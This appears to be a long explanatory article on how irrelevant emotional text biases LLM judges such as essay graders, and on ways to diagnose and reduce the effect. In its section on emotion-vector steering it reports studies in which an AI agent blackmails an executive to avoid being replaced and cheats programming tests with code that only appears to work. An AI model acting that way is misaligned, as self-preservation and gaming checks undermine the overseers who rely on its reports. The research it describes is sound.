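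Exploration also depends on details that should be irrelevant. Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026), in *Semantic Bandits*, found that models explored less when the options had meaningful names, which badly hurt their performance if the names suggested the wrong option. Models also explored much more when rewards were negative than when equivalent rewards were positive. A researcher who tests emotional text with a single set of names and payouts could therefore find an effect that disappears when the names or payouts change.

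Shopping is closer to the work that people give agents. *Assessing and alleviating state anxiety in large language models* (2025) found that traumatic stories raised the anxiety GPT-4 reported and that mindfulness exercises partly lowered it, but it didn't measure purchases. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) did, in a realistic online store, and found that prices, ratings and psychological nudges substantially shifted agents' choices. It didn't test unrelated emotional text, but researchers could add some to the same kind of store.

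For example, an agent could read an email in which a stranger describes a burglary, or a neutral email of the same length, before buying a week's groceries for $80. Each completed basket would count as one observation, scored for cost, nutrition and whether it includes everything on the list. The log of the agent's searches would show whether it compared fewer products after the burglary email, even if its basket was equally good. As a positive control, the shopping list could mention a nut allergy, which should change what the agent buys.

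## Finding out why a judgment shifted

Suppose the university repeats its test with enough message sets to be confident that sad messages lower grades by two points compared with neutral ones. It still doesn't know why. The model might have mistaken the sad student for the essay's author, or it might have distinguished between the two students and graded more harshly anyway. Clearer labels could fix the first problem but might not help with the second.

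### Five explanations

The model may treat the message as evidence about the case, for example by assuming that the grieving student wrote the essay. It may treat the message as a hint about what the user wants, since a teacher who puts a sad message above an essay could be asking for a certain tone. The message's emotional meaning may persist in the model's activations, so that something like "sad" is still active when it chooses the grade. If the model has already graded other work, it may be staying consistent with those grades. Or any added text may change the grade, whatever the text is about.

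| Explanation | Test | Result if the explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence about the case | Change whose emotion it is | The shift shrinks as the person becomes less connected to the essay |
| Hint about the user's wishes | State that software added the message and the teacher hasn't seen it | The shift shrinks, even with the same student and the same words |
| Emotion carried forward | Measure emotion-related activations just before the grade, then cancel the change | The sad message changes them, and canceling the change restores the grade |
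| Consistency with earlier verdicts | Keep the message but remove the earlier verdicts | The shift disappears |
| Disturbance from any text | Swap in a neutral message | The neutral message shifts the grade just as much |

The easiest test is to replace the emotional text with neutral text. In the university's example, grades fell by four points after sad messages and by two after neutral ones, so the effect of adding any text at all can explain only half of the four-point drop.

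Temkit found that in batch grading, earlier verdicts can shift later ones even without any emotional text. A sad message could also start such a shift. It might lower the first essay's grade, and the model might then grade the second and third to be consistent with it. To check for this, the university could delete the message after the first grade but leave the grade in place. If the later grades stay low, the first grade is causing the shift, and if they rise, the message was affecting them directly.

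### Changing whose emotion it is

To test the evidence explanation, the university could attribute the same sad words to the essay's author, a classmate, a student at another university, or a character in a novel that the model has just proofread. If the model is using the message as evidence, the shift should be largest for the author and close to zero for the character. If the words themselves cause the shift, it should be about the same for all four.

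Research on semantic leakage suggests that words can affect a model's output even when they describe someone else. Gonen, Blevins and colleagues introduced the term in *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?* (2024) for cases where irrelevant information in a prompt affects what a model writes, and they measured the effect in 13 models. For instance, a model told that a man likes yellow may complete a sentence about his job with "school bus driver". One could defend that answer as a poor attempt to infer what the man is like from the only fact available.

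Chen, West and Gonen (2026), in *Guilt by Association*, tested that defense by changing whom the fact was about. Every prompt said that Henry likes koalas, but some then asked for Henry's favorite food and others for Michael's. They counted how often the answer was closer in meaning to koalas than the answer given when the prompt left out the koala sentence. For all nine models, the rate was well above the 50% expected by chance when the fact was about someone else. For four of them, it was higher than when the fact was about the same person.

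In a second experiment, a person either shopped at a place with a gender stereotype, such as a cosmetics store, or walked past it. Across four base models (those without training as assistants), shopping there multiplied the odds of the stereotyped pronoun by about 2.2 on average, and walking past multiplied them by about 1.9. On the logarithmic scale that Chen and colleagues used, the effect of walking past was 81% as large as the effect of shopping.

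The disturbance that any added text might cause can't easily explain these results, because it wouldn't move answers toward koalas in particular. But the prompts were only two sentences long, and a writer who mentions Henry's koalas just before Michael's food usually has a reason, so a model might be inferring a connection. Completing a sentence also leaves a model far more freedom than grading with a rubric. Chen and colleagues conclude that leakage doesn't come from building a profile of one person. Their results show that a profile isn't necessary, but they don't rule out other inferences from the text.

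Köprü, Mashal and colleagues study emotion more directly in *Am I Blue or Is My Hobby Counting Teardrops?* (2025). They put a pleasant, neutral or unpleasant sentence before an unfinished one, as in "I lost my keys on the way here. Her passion is". They call it expression leakage when the completion moves toward the emotion of the added sentence. On their 60 handwritten examples, this happened 65% to 77% of the time in 12 small models, and unpleasant sentences leaked more than pleasant ones.

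However, the leakage rate compares completions after an emotional sentence with completions after no added sentence, even though the data set includes neutral sentences. If any extra sentence made completions more vivid, both pleasant and unpleasant words could become more common, and the rate would exceed 50% even if no emotion transferred. Some examples also prompt the model to continue a story. After "She received an angry phone call", one model wrote that a painting revealed a dark secret about her husband's past. That is a reasonable way to connect two sentences about the same woman, but it is weak evidence of how the model would grade an essay.

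### Naming the source

People discount a mood when they notice it has an unrelated source. To test whether a model does the same, researchers can state the message's source in a note between the message and the essay. The note shouldn't tell the model to ignore the message, because that would instead test whether the model follows instructions.

The test needs other notes for comparison. A note of similar length about how the software stores messages would draw attention to the message without identifying whose it is. Another note could explain only the emotional tone, attributing it to a faulty translation program that makes every message sound sadder than the original. This second note is the closest counterpart to Schwarz and Clore's story about the room. Each note should appear after both sad and neutral messages, because a note can change grades by itself.

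Here are some invented results:

| Note | Grade after neutral message | Grade after sad message | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.0 | 68.0 | −2.0 |
| How the software stores messages | 69.5 | 67.7 | −1.8 |
| The writer is a student on another course | 69.4 | 68.9 | −0.5 |
| A translation fault makes messages sound sadder | 69.5 | 67.8 | −1.7 |

Naming the writer reduces the shift by 1.3 points more than the storage note does, while explaining the tone makes almost no difference. In this example, the model seems to disregard a message about someone else, but not an emotional tone with an irrelevant cause.

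This test needs much more data than the original one. The reduction is the difference between two shifts, so with independent samples its variance is twice that of a single shift. Detecting a note that halves the shift therefore takes about eight times as many grades per condition as detecting the shift itself. There are also four conditions instead of two, so the total is about 16 times as large. Using the same essays and messages with every note lowers that number, because much of the variation among the essays and messages cancels out.

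The five explanations predict different results. If the model was using the message as evidence, a note attributing it to someone on another course should remove most of the shift. If the model was guessing at the teacher's wishes, the note should reduce the shift more when it also says that software added the message automatically. A shift caused by earlier verdicts should remain, and so should one that any added text would cause, though the note's extra words might increase it. The prediction is least clear if the shift came from emotion carried forward, because the note might change which parts of the context affect the grade, or might come too late to have an effect.

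If naming the source reduces the effect, that would not prove that the model has a human-like mechanism. People who discount a mood are correcting for a feeling, but a model could produce the same drop without any feeling, by inferring that another student's message isn't evidence about this essay. It could also treat the note as a polite instruction to disregard the message. And because the human experiments are famous, a model that recognizes the design might reproduce the expected result.

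A difference between the effects of pleasant and unpleasant messages wouldn't show why a judgment shifted either. People in the 1983 experiments discounted only bad moods. A model's shift might likewise shrink only after unpleasant messages, but possibly because unpleasant text had more effect to begin with, as it did in Köprü and colleagues' study.

A note can also make a model overcorrect. Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, gave models a secret word and asked them to write a story without revealing it. A reader model then saw two stories and had to pick the one whose writer had been given that word. When Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the stories, the reader was right 78% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. When the instructions also told Opus to avoid anything associated with the word, the reader was right only 25% of the time, because the stories had moved conspicuously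 away from the word. For example, when the word was "patience", Opus wrote about a man who throws a plate and speeds down a highway.

A grader that detects a sad message might add marks to compensate for the message's effect. If it adds too many to some essays and too few to others, the average shift could be zero even though individual grades still depend on the message. Researchers could check for this by comparing the average size of the shifts, regardless of direction, with how much grades vary between two neutral messages.

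Measuring the model's activations would make the comparison with people more informative. In the weather study, mentioning the weather left people's moods unchanged but stopped those moods from affecting how satisfied they said they were with their lives. A model would be doing the same if an emotion-related activation remained after the note but no longer affected the grade. If the activation also disappears, the model has stopped carrying the emotion forward, which is different from discounting it.

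### How Anthropic extracted emotion vectors

The most detailed study of emotion in a model's activations is *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026), which examined Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each of 171 emotion words, the researchers had the model write 1,200 short stories, spread over 100 topics, about a character who feels that emotion.

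They then ran the stories back through the model and recorded its activations at each layer. The model processes every token through a series of layers, and each layer adds to a long list of numbers that represents the token in context. For each story, they averaged these numbers from the 50th token onward, by which point the emotion should be clear. The vector for an emotion *e* is

$$v_e = \bar{h}_e - \frac{1}{171}\sum_{k=1}^{171}\bar{h}_k$$

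where $\bar{h}_e$ is the average activation over all the stories for that emotion. Subtracting the overall average removes what the stories have in common. Sofroniew and colleagues also removed the main patterns of variation found in unemotional text, which reduced the influence of features unrelated to emotion.

Several checks suggest that the vectors capture more than emotional vocabulary. When a user mentioned taking a painkiller, the "afraid" vector became more active as the dose rose to a dangerous level, although only the number had changed. The main dimension along which the vectors differ correlates with human ratings of valence (r = 0.81), and the second correlates with ratings of arousal (r = 0.66).

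### Whether the emotion lasts

In one experiment, a user says that things in their ten-year marriage have been either "really hard" or "really good" lately. The rest of the message, which describes a big anniversary party with friends and live music and asks what to do, is the same in both versions. Early layers showed a large difference between the versions at "hard" or "good" and almost none in the shared text that followed. Late layers kept a difference through the shared text, though it was small for much of the party description. It was pronounced at the colon after "Assistant", the last token before the reply, where the "happy" vector was much more active in the good version.

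Activations at that colon also predicted the emotional content of the reply. Across eight other prompts, the correlation was 0.87, compared with 0.59 for activations at the end of the user's message.

The experiment shows that emotional context can affect how a model represents later, identical words. It doesn't show that irrelevant emotion has this effect, because trouble in a marriage is relevant to advice about an anniversary party. To test incidental emotion, researchers could describe a stranger's marriage as hard or good, finish that conversation, and then give the model an essay to grade.

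Another result suggests that a stranger's emotions would have a smaller effect. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote 16 passages about two people with different emotions. When the text referred to one person again, the vector for that person's emotion became active in later layers, while the vector for the other person's emotion stayed low. If the model tracks who feels what this well, the bereaved student's grief should have little effect on its judgment of an essay that never mentions her. Chen and colleagues' results suggest the opposite, but they come mostly from much smaller models writing open-ended completions.

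Sofroniew and colleagues also looked for an emotional state that stays active whatever the model is writing about. They trained a classifier on dialogues in which characters expressed an emotion, hid it, or talked about something else. On new dialogues of the same kinds, it picked the right emotion out of 15 between 39% and 83% of the time, compared with 7% by chance. But its responses to ordinary documents were weak, and the strongest were to passages with little discernible emotion. They concluded that the classifier had probably learned quirks of the training dialogues.

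They therefore found no good evidence of anything like a persistent mood. The emotion vectors are mainly local and follow the emotion relevant to the words the model is about to produce. An earlier message could still influence a grade without a lasting state, because the model can draw on information stored for earlier tokens when it produces the grade. A lasting state could also exist in a form that this classifier couldn't detect.

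### What steering changed

To test whether the vectors affect behavior, Sofroniew and colleagues steered the model with them. They first had the model choose between every pair of 64 activities and summarized its preferences with Elo scores, which are also used to rate chess players. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read an activity raised that activity's score by an average of 212 points, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity with a 50% chance of being chosen over another would have a 77% chance with "blissful" added and a 15% chance with "hostile" added.

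They then steered the model in two tests of misconduct. In the first, an AI agent learns from company emails that an executive plans to replace it and is having an affair, so the agent could blackmail the executive. In the second, no honest solution to a programming task can pass its tests, but the model can cheat with code that only appears to work.

| Behavior | No steering | More "desperate" | Less "calm" | More "calm" |
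|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail | 22% | 72% | 66% | 0% |
| Cheating on one programming task | 30% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

The added vectors in this table were 5% as large as a typical activation. Across seven programming tasks, the cheating rate rose from about 5% when "desperate" was strongly suppressed to about 70% when it was strongly boosted. Steering with "happy" and steering with "sad" both reduced blackmail, so valence alone doesn't explain the effect. Moderate "angry" steering increased blackmail, but stronger steering made the model expose the affair to the whole company instead.

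In a test of how the model responds to unlikely claims and to criticism, steering with the "happy", "loving" and "calm" vectors made it more sycophantic, while steering with the "desperate", "angry" and "afraid" vectors made it harsher. This is the closest result to grading, so a grader in which the "angry" vector is active might write harsher comments, although nobody measured grades.

As with Tak and colleagues' steering, these results don't show that ordinary unrelated text activates the vectors at the moment of judgment, or that it activates them as strongly as steering does. In the preference experiment, the researchers steered the words describing the activity itself, which is closer to changing the emotional tone of an essay than to placing a sad message before it.

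The blackmail test also illustrates the difference between another person's emotion and the agent's own situation. *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the research, reports that the "desperate" vector was active while the model read the executive's panicked emails and later spiked as the model reasoned about its own replacement. This pattern doesn't show that the executive's panic caused the blackmail. The test used an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 because the final version recognized the scenario as a test too often to blackmail anyone.

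When "desperate" steering made the model cheat on the programming task, its reasoning contained no clear signs of desperation. A calm explanation of a grade is therefore weak evidence that emotion did not affect the grade.

### Bias inside LLM judges

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, used similar methods on models that grade answers. They took answers from nine benchmarks, added seven kinds of cue, such as a note that most reviewers had found the answer unhelpful, and had seven judge models score the answers from 1 to 10. When Llama-3.1-8B was the judge, the note lowered the average score by 1.56 points, while rewording answers in a bitter, emotional tone lowered it by only 0.07.

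That small effect contrasts with Ye and colleagues' finding that emotional rewriting often reversed a judge's choice between two answers. The two studies used different models and rewrites, and when a judge compares two answers, a slight preference can change the verdict.

In three open models, Xu and colleagues recorded activations at the last token before the score. For each cue, they found a vector for how activations moved when the cue clearly changed the score. Adding this vector to the activations for a clean answer reproduced the biased score, and subtracting it from those for a biased answer brought the score close to normal. Random vectors of the same size had effects at least ten times smaller. A vector for a different cue had an effect in between, so the vectors are partly specific to each cue.

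A model judge might reasonably treat other reviewers' opinions as evidence, so Xu and colleagues asked people to rate answers with and without four of the cues. The cues barely changed people's ratings, which Xu and colleagues take as a sign that the model judges overreact. But people saw both versions side by side and could tell that the answers were the same, while the model judges scored one answer at a time. A fairer test would show each person only one version.

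The study also shows that a judge's activations can reflect a cue that doesn't change its verdict, so finding a change in activations isn't enough to explain a shifted judgment. A classifier using the activations scored 0.97 at telling altered answers from the originals, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Predicting which answers would lose at least a point was harder. The score was 0.82 on three benchmarks left out of training, compared with 0.63 for a language model that read only the text.

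All these cues were in or attached to the answer being graded. We don't yet know whether the same directions respond to an unrelated message earlier in the context.

### Replications on open models

Other researchers have reproduced the structure of the emotion vectors better than their effects on behavior. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) found that the main dimension of the vectors correlated with valence at 0.76 in Apertus-8B and 0.83 in Gemma-4-E4B, close to Claude's 0.81. The correlation with arousal was less stable. It reached 0.45 with stories written by Gemma but stayed below 0.21 with those written by Apertus, so a measure of arousal may depend on which model wrote the stories.

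*Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) found a similar structure in Gemma-2-27B, which has no assistant training. But at least 52% of the emotion vectors were most active on tokens that don't express a concept. Even in documents that contained a vector's emotion word, the peak fell on that word only 6.1% of the time. One high reading on a sadness vector therefore doesn't prove that a model is representing sadness.

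There is less evidence on behavior. Hong (2026), in *Reproduction Report (Part 1)*, also found the correlation between emotion vectors and preferences in Llama 3.1 8B. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs "Feel"?*, steered Llama-3.2-3B to express a chosen emotion 91% of the time, but they measured the tone of its writing, not its judgments. In *Emotion Geometry in Open-Weight Language Models*, the marketing firm DEJAN repeated the blackmail test on Gemma4-31B and found that steering had only modest effects. That model blackmailed 86% of the time without steering, which left little room for an increase.

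Fixed answers can also hide an effect. In *Auditing Emotion-Vector-Steered Political Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, Windeck, OSullivan and Jakob tested steering on a German questionnaire that matches voters with parties. Qwen-2.5-7B's answers were fixed on 89% of the statements, so it was a poor model for detecting a shift.

### Measuring emotion at the grade

The university could use these methods on an open model to test whether emotion carried forward explains its two-point drop. It would compare the "sad" vector's activation at the last token before the grade after sad messages and after neutral ones. Shu, Singh and ElSherief (2026) found in *From Syntax to Emotion* that emotion features appear mainly in later layers in Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1, so measurements from early layers could miss them.

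If *h* is the activation at that token and $\hat{v}$ is the "sad" vector scaled to length one, the change caused by the sad messages is

$$\Delta a = \bar{h}_{\text{sad}}\cdot\hat{v} - \bar{h}_{\text{neutral}}\cdot\hat{v}$$

The university would then add $\Delta a\,\hat{v}$ to the activations after neutral messages and subtract it after sad ones. This steers the model by the amount the messages produce, rather than an amount chosen to give a visible effect. If adding it lowers grades by nearly two points and subtracting it raises them by about as much, while random vectors of the same size do neither, the "sad" direction can account for most of the drop. If $\Delta a$ is large but steering by it doesn't change the grade, the model represents the sadness without using it in this judgment.

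A positive result would still have more than one possible explanation. Activations just before a reply partly reflect the tone of the reply the model is about to give, so the "sad" vector could activate because the model has guessed that the teacher wants a somber response. The university should repeat the measurement with a note saying that software added the message and the teacher hasn't seen it. If both the activation and the drop disappear, the model was probably responding to what it thought the teacher wanted. If both remain, and also remain when the message belongs to a character in a novel, carried-over emotion is the better explanation.

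When a model reasons before grading, the message may affect the reasoning first. By the time the model reaches the grade, the "sad" vector may be inactive even though a harsh paragraph about the essay is already in the context. The university should therefore also measure and steer activations at the start of the reasoning. Outsiders usually can't measure activations in closed models, so they have to rely on changing the message, its owner, the note and the earlier verdicts.

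## Reducing the effect

An operator can prevent a sad message from changing a grade without knowing why it has that effect. If the message never reaches the grader, none of the five explanations can apply. Removing the text is therefore the first remedy to try, and the others are for systems where the text has to stay.

### Removing the text

For batch grading, the operator should open a fresh context for each essay, containing only the instructions, the rubric and the essay. The operator should also turn off stored memory and document search unless the task needs them.

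Temkit recommends fresh contexts for decisions with serious consequences, but warns that they cost more because they lose prompt caching, a discount on text the provider has recently processed. Fresh contexts can still cost less overall, because a running conversation usually resends all the earlier items with each new one. Suppose there are 50 essays of 1,500 tokens each, the instructions take 2,000 tokens, and repeated text costs a tenth of the normal price. Leaving out the model's replies, the running conversation costs as much as 270,000 full-price tokens, while fresh contexts cost 175,000 even with no discount. Fresh contexts cost more when the items are short and the instructions are long and not discounted.

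The text has to be left out, because asking a model to act as if it weren't there works badly. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) gave two models 65 yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan, and varied the person's race and gender. They compared each answer with the same model's answer to the case without those details. For GPT-4.1, the average difference was 3.85 on the log-odds scale.

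| What GPT-4.1 received | Average difference from its blinded answer |
|---|---|
| Full case | 3.85 |
| Full case, with an instruction to ignore race and gender | 4.64 |
| Full case, then a redacted copy to judge alone | 7.25 |
| Full case, with a request to answer as if it didn't know | 9.24 |

Part of the increase may come from the extra wording, which also made GPT-4.1 more likely to answer yes in general. The models came closer to their blinded answers only when a separate copy judged the redacted case and reported its verdict.

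Operators should use the blinded copy's verdict directly. In a second experiment, on disputes between the user and someone else, GPT-4.1 overruled its blinded copy 21% of the time, and did so more often when the copy had sided against the user.

Emotional content is harder to delete when it is mixed with evidence, as in a customer's complaint. *System 2 Attention (is something you might need too)* (2023) proposes that a model first rewrite the context to leave out irrelevant material, then answer from the rewritten version alone. According to *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026), this method beat ordinary prompting on question answering, math word problems and long-form writing when the context contained opinions or irrelevant information.

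The model doing the rewriting still reads the emotional text, so the emotion could influence which facts it keeps. It can also leave traces of the emotion in the rewrite. Christian and Mazor told models to ignore race and gender, then had them write their own redacted prompts. Gendered pronouns remained in 33% of GPT-4.1's prompts and 78% of those from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B.

Removing emotional content can also remove relevant facts. "I was so cold that I cried all night" may be the only sentence in a tenant's complaint that shows the heating failed. Deleting such context can make judgments worse. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) found that on one of its two datasets, safety judges consistently did better when the prompt included context explaining a request, while irrelevant context barely affected most of them.

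An operator can check for both problems by running the extraction step on the same file twice, once with a sad version of the irrelevant passage and once with a neutral version. The two lists of facts should match. The operator can also measure how much evidence the step loses by planting ten relevant facts in the file and counting how many appear in the list.

### Mixing the order

If items must share a context, the operator can at least avoid long runs of the same verdict. Temkit tested this by having three models judge 21 items in one conversation, with their earlier answers kept in the context. In one version, the good items came first, then the ambiguous ones, then the bad. The rate of "no" verdicts rose from 7% at the start to 100% by the fourteenth item. Temkit attributes the rise to the accumulating history, but a perfect judge would also say "no" more often as the items got worse.

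Mixing good and bad items removed the trend, but the verdicts still differed from those in fresh conversations (*d* = −0.46). Temkit describes this as a drift toward "no", but as in the main experiment, the negative value may instead reflect a drift toward approval, so operators who use this remedy should measure the direction in their own system.

Mixing by verdict also requires guessing each verdict beforehand. Random order avoids that, and it stops the same kind of student from always following the same kind of message. It doesn't protect the student whose essay comes right after the message about a bereavement. If the budget covers only some fresh contexts, they should go to the items on which the model is least consistent, since conversation history shifts those judgments most.

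### Writing explicit criteria

Detailed criteria make a model rely less on its general impression. A model might judge "substantial progress" by impression, but it can count "complete drafts of at least half the required sections." However, a rule based on counting may miss what the teacher cares about.

Chun and Elkins found near-zero shifts under written rules, which is consistent with this remedy but doesn't show that the rules caused the stability. They removed the clauses that declared hardship stories inadmissible, but kept criteria such as the 680 credit score in every version. We don't know how the same models would have decided such easy cases without any criteria. A direct test would have models grade the same borderline essays after sad and neutral messages, both with a detailed rubric and with only "grade this out of 100". A smaller shift with the rubric would show that it helps.

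*Curse of Knowledge* (2025) found that giving judges richer evaluation material raised their overall accuracy but also introduced new biases, which made performance worse in some cases.

### Telling the model to ignore it

The easiest remedy is to instruct the model to ignore irrelevant text, but the evidence that this works is poor. Shaw and colleagues added such an instruction to their clear-cut moral dilemmas. The table shows how many percentage points less often each model chose the moral action after unpleasant stories than after neutral ones.

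| Model | No instruction | Told to ignore irrelevant context |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 9.1 | 7.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 3.4 | 3.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.1 | 0.8 |

Shaw and colleagues report that the effect grew in both Gemma and Llama. The absolute shift from baseline did grow in both, but Llama's gap between unpleasant and neutral stories shrank slightly. They did not test the instruction on the Norm Bank questions, where there was far more to correct.

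Köprü and colleagues tested a similar instruction on six small assistant models. The average rate at which emotion leaked into completions stayed at 70% on their handwritten examples and rose from 74% to 77% on their automatically generated ones. In Chun and Elkins's cases there was little for an instruction to correct, because the average shift was about a point or less whether the instruction was explicit, milder or absent.

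Instructions can also overcorrect. GPT-4.1 favored the user in Christian and Mazor's disputes, but became significantly biased against the user when told not to be sycophantic. *CogBias* (2026) found that debiasing instructions raised accuracy on framing questions from 17.7% to 24.3%, but lowered it on halo-effect questions from 57.9% to 44.6%. Halo effects, in which one impression influences all other judgments, are closer to what a grader has to resist. Explaining the psychology of bias to a model may be even worse. In *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026), telling models to act as rational investors helped modestly, but giving them the key findings of a classic paper on human biases cut rational answers by about 29%.

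Christian and Mazor cite research in which people, too, could not estimate what they would have thought without a piece of information, even when paid to try. People can discount a feeling only if they notice where it came from, so a plain note that the previous message came from another student is a better first attempt than "ignore all emotion". That instruction could also lead a model to disregard a patient's pain.

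The best evidence for prompting comes from *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which tested three recent models on seven biases. Warning the judge about a bias in advance improved results in 13 of the 21 model-bias combinations and worsened them in seven. Having the judge review its first verdict for bias improved results in 20. On a test of preference for positively worded answers, the review raised Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy from 86.4% to 89.8%, and a version of the review that didn't name the bias did just as well.

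The review adds at least one more model call per item. Also, the emotion in this test was in the answers being judged. In the three tests that Yin and colleagues built themselves, the wrong answer always had the fake citation, the confident tone or the polished formatting. A judge that distrusted every citation would therefore get a perfect score on the citation test but fail on a good answer with real citations.

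### Reasoning, model size and training

Turning on step-by-step reasoning is easy to try, but studies differ on how much it helps. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) found that it made judges more robust to every bias tested, including distraction by irrelevant details. *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that reasoning models remain susceptible to such biases, with some improvement on factual content. These findings can both be true if reasoning reduces the biases without eliminating them.

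Reasoning did not reduce the effect in the one direct test with emotional stories, a small comparison by Shaw and colleagues. Unpleasant stories lowered Qwen3-4B's moral choices by 4.4 points relative to neutral stories when reasoning was on, and by 3.5 points when it was off. In the gambling experiments, reasoning also gave models more chance to act out an assigned emotion, so it may help only when the model uses it to question whether the text is relevant.

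Larger models tend to be less affected, with exceptions. Köprü and colleagues found less leakage in larger models of the same family. In Shaw and colleagues' tests, the gap between unpleasant and neutral stories was 4.5 points for the smallest Qwen3 model and 1.2 for the largest, but 2.3 for Gemma-3-4B and 10.9 for Gemma-3-27B. For a different bias, *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that swapping the order of two answers changed 32% of the weakest judge's verdicts and still changed 14.7% of the verdicts from one of the stronger judges.

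Instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, has no consistent effect either. Shaw and colleagues found that all three tuned models they tested had larger gaps after unpleasant stories than their untuned versions did. But the untuned versions chose the moral action only 65% to 73% of the time with no story, so they may have been less responsive to everything in the prompt. Köprü and colleagues found that tuning reduced leakage in the larger Llama models on handwritten examples, but increased it in five of six models on generated ones.

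Developers can also train a model to resist irrelevant cues. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, trained Gemini 2.5 Flash to behave the same with and without additions such as leading questions, which made it less susceptible to them. But a model trained this way may learn to ignore cues in general. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) compared four such methods on two small models and found that each made cues less influential whether they were right or wrong. The methods also worked mostly when the cue came before the answer options, as it had in training.

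### Averaging several verdicts

Averaging judges' scores reduces random variation but not a shared bias. If every judge scores two points lower after a sad message, the average of a hundred judges' scores is also two points lower.

Even the random part shrinks less than one might expect, because judges make similar mistakes. If the errors of *K* judges have an average correlation of ρ, the panel is worth

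$$K_{\text{eff}} = \frac{K}{1+(K-1)\rho}$$

independent votes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine was worth about two, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.44, and that the best single judge beat the panel. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* reports that mixing model families did not make errors independent when all the judges received the same prompt.

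Averaging over contexts is more useful. If the university grades every essay once after each of the same ten messages and averages the results, no student gains an advantage from which message happened to come first. All the grades may still be too low, and grading an essay ten times takes more computation than grading it once in a fresh context.

### Checking that the remedy works

Any remedy should pass the same tests as the original grader. Suppose sad messages lower grades by six points compared with neutral ones, and deleting a paragraph worth ten points lowers them by ten. The university tries an instruction to "keep marks steady and don't be swayed", then tries fresh contexts. It also tests a real correction to the rubric, sent in the same earlier message as the emotional text. These results are invented:

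| Change in grade | No remedy | "Keep marks steady" | Fresh context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sad message instead of neutral | −6 | −1 | 0 |
| Paragraph deleted | −10 | −5 | −10 |
| Rubric correction in the earlier message | −4 | −2 | 0 |

The instruction looks successful if the university measures only the first row. It does more than compress all the grades, since halving every difference would have left a shift of three points. But it fails the positive control because it also halves a real difference between essays. The grader now deducts five points for leaving out the paragraph, when it should deduct ten.

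The fresh context passes the first two tests but fails the third, because it removes the correction to the rubric along with the mention of grief. Putting rubric changes in the instructions easily fixes this. The university should then confirm the result with new essays and new messages, because the remedy that performs best out of several on one set of data will usually look better than it is.
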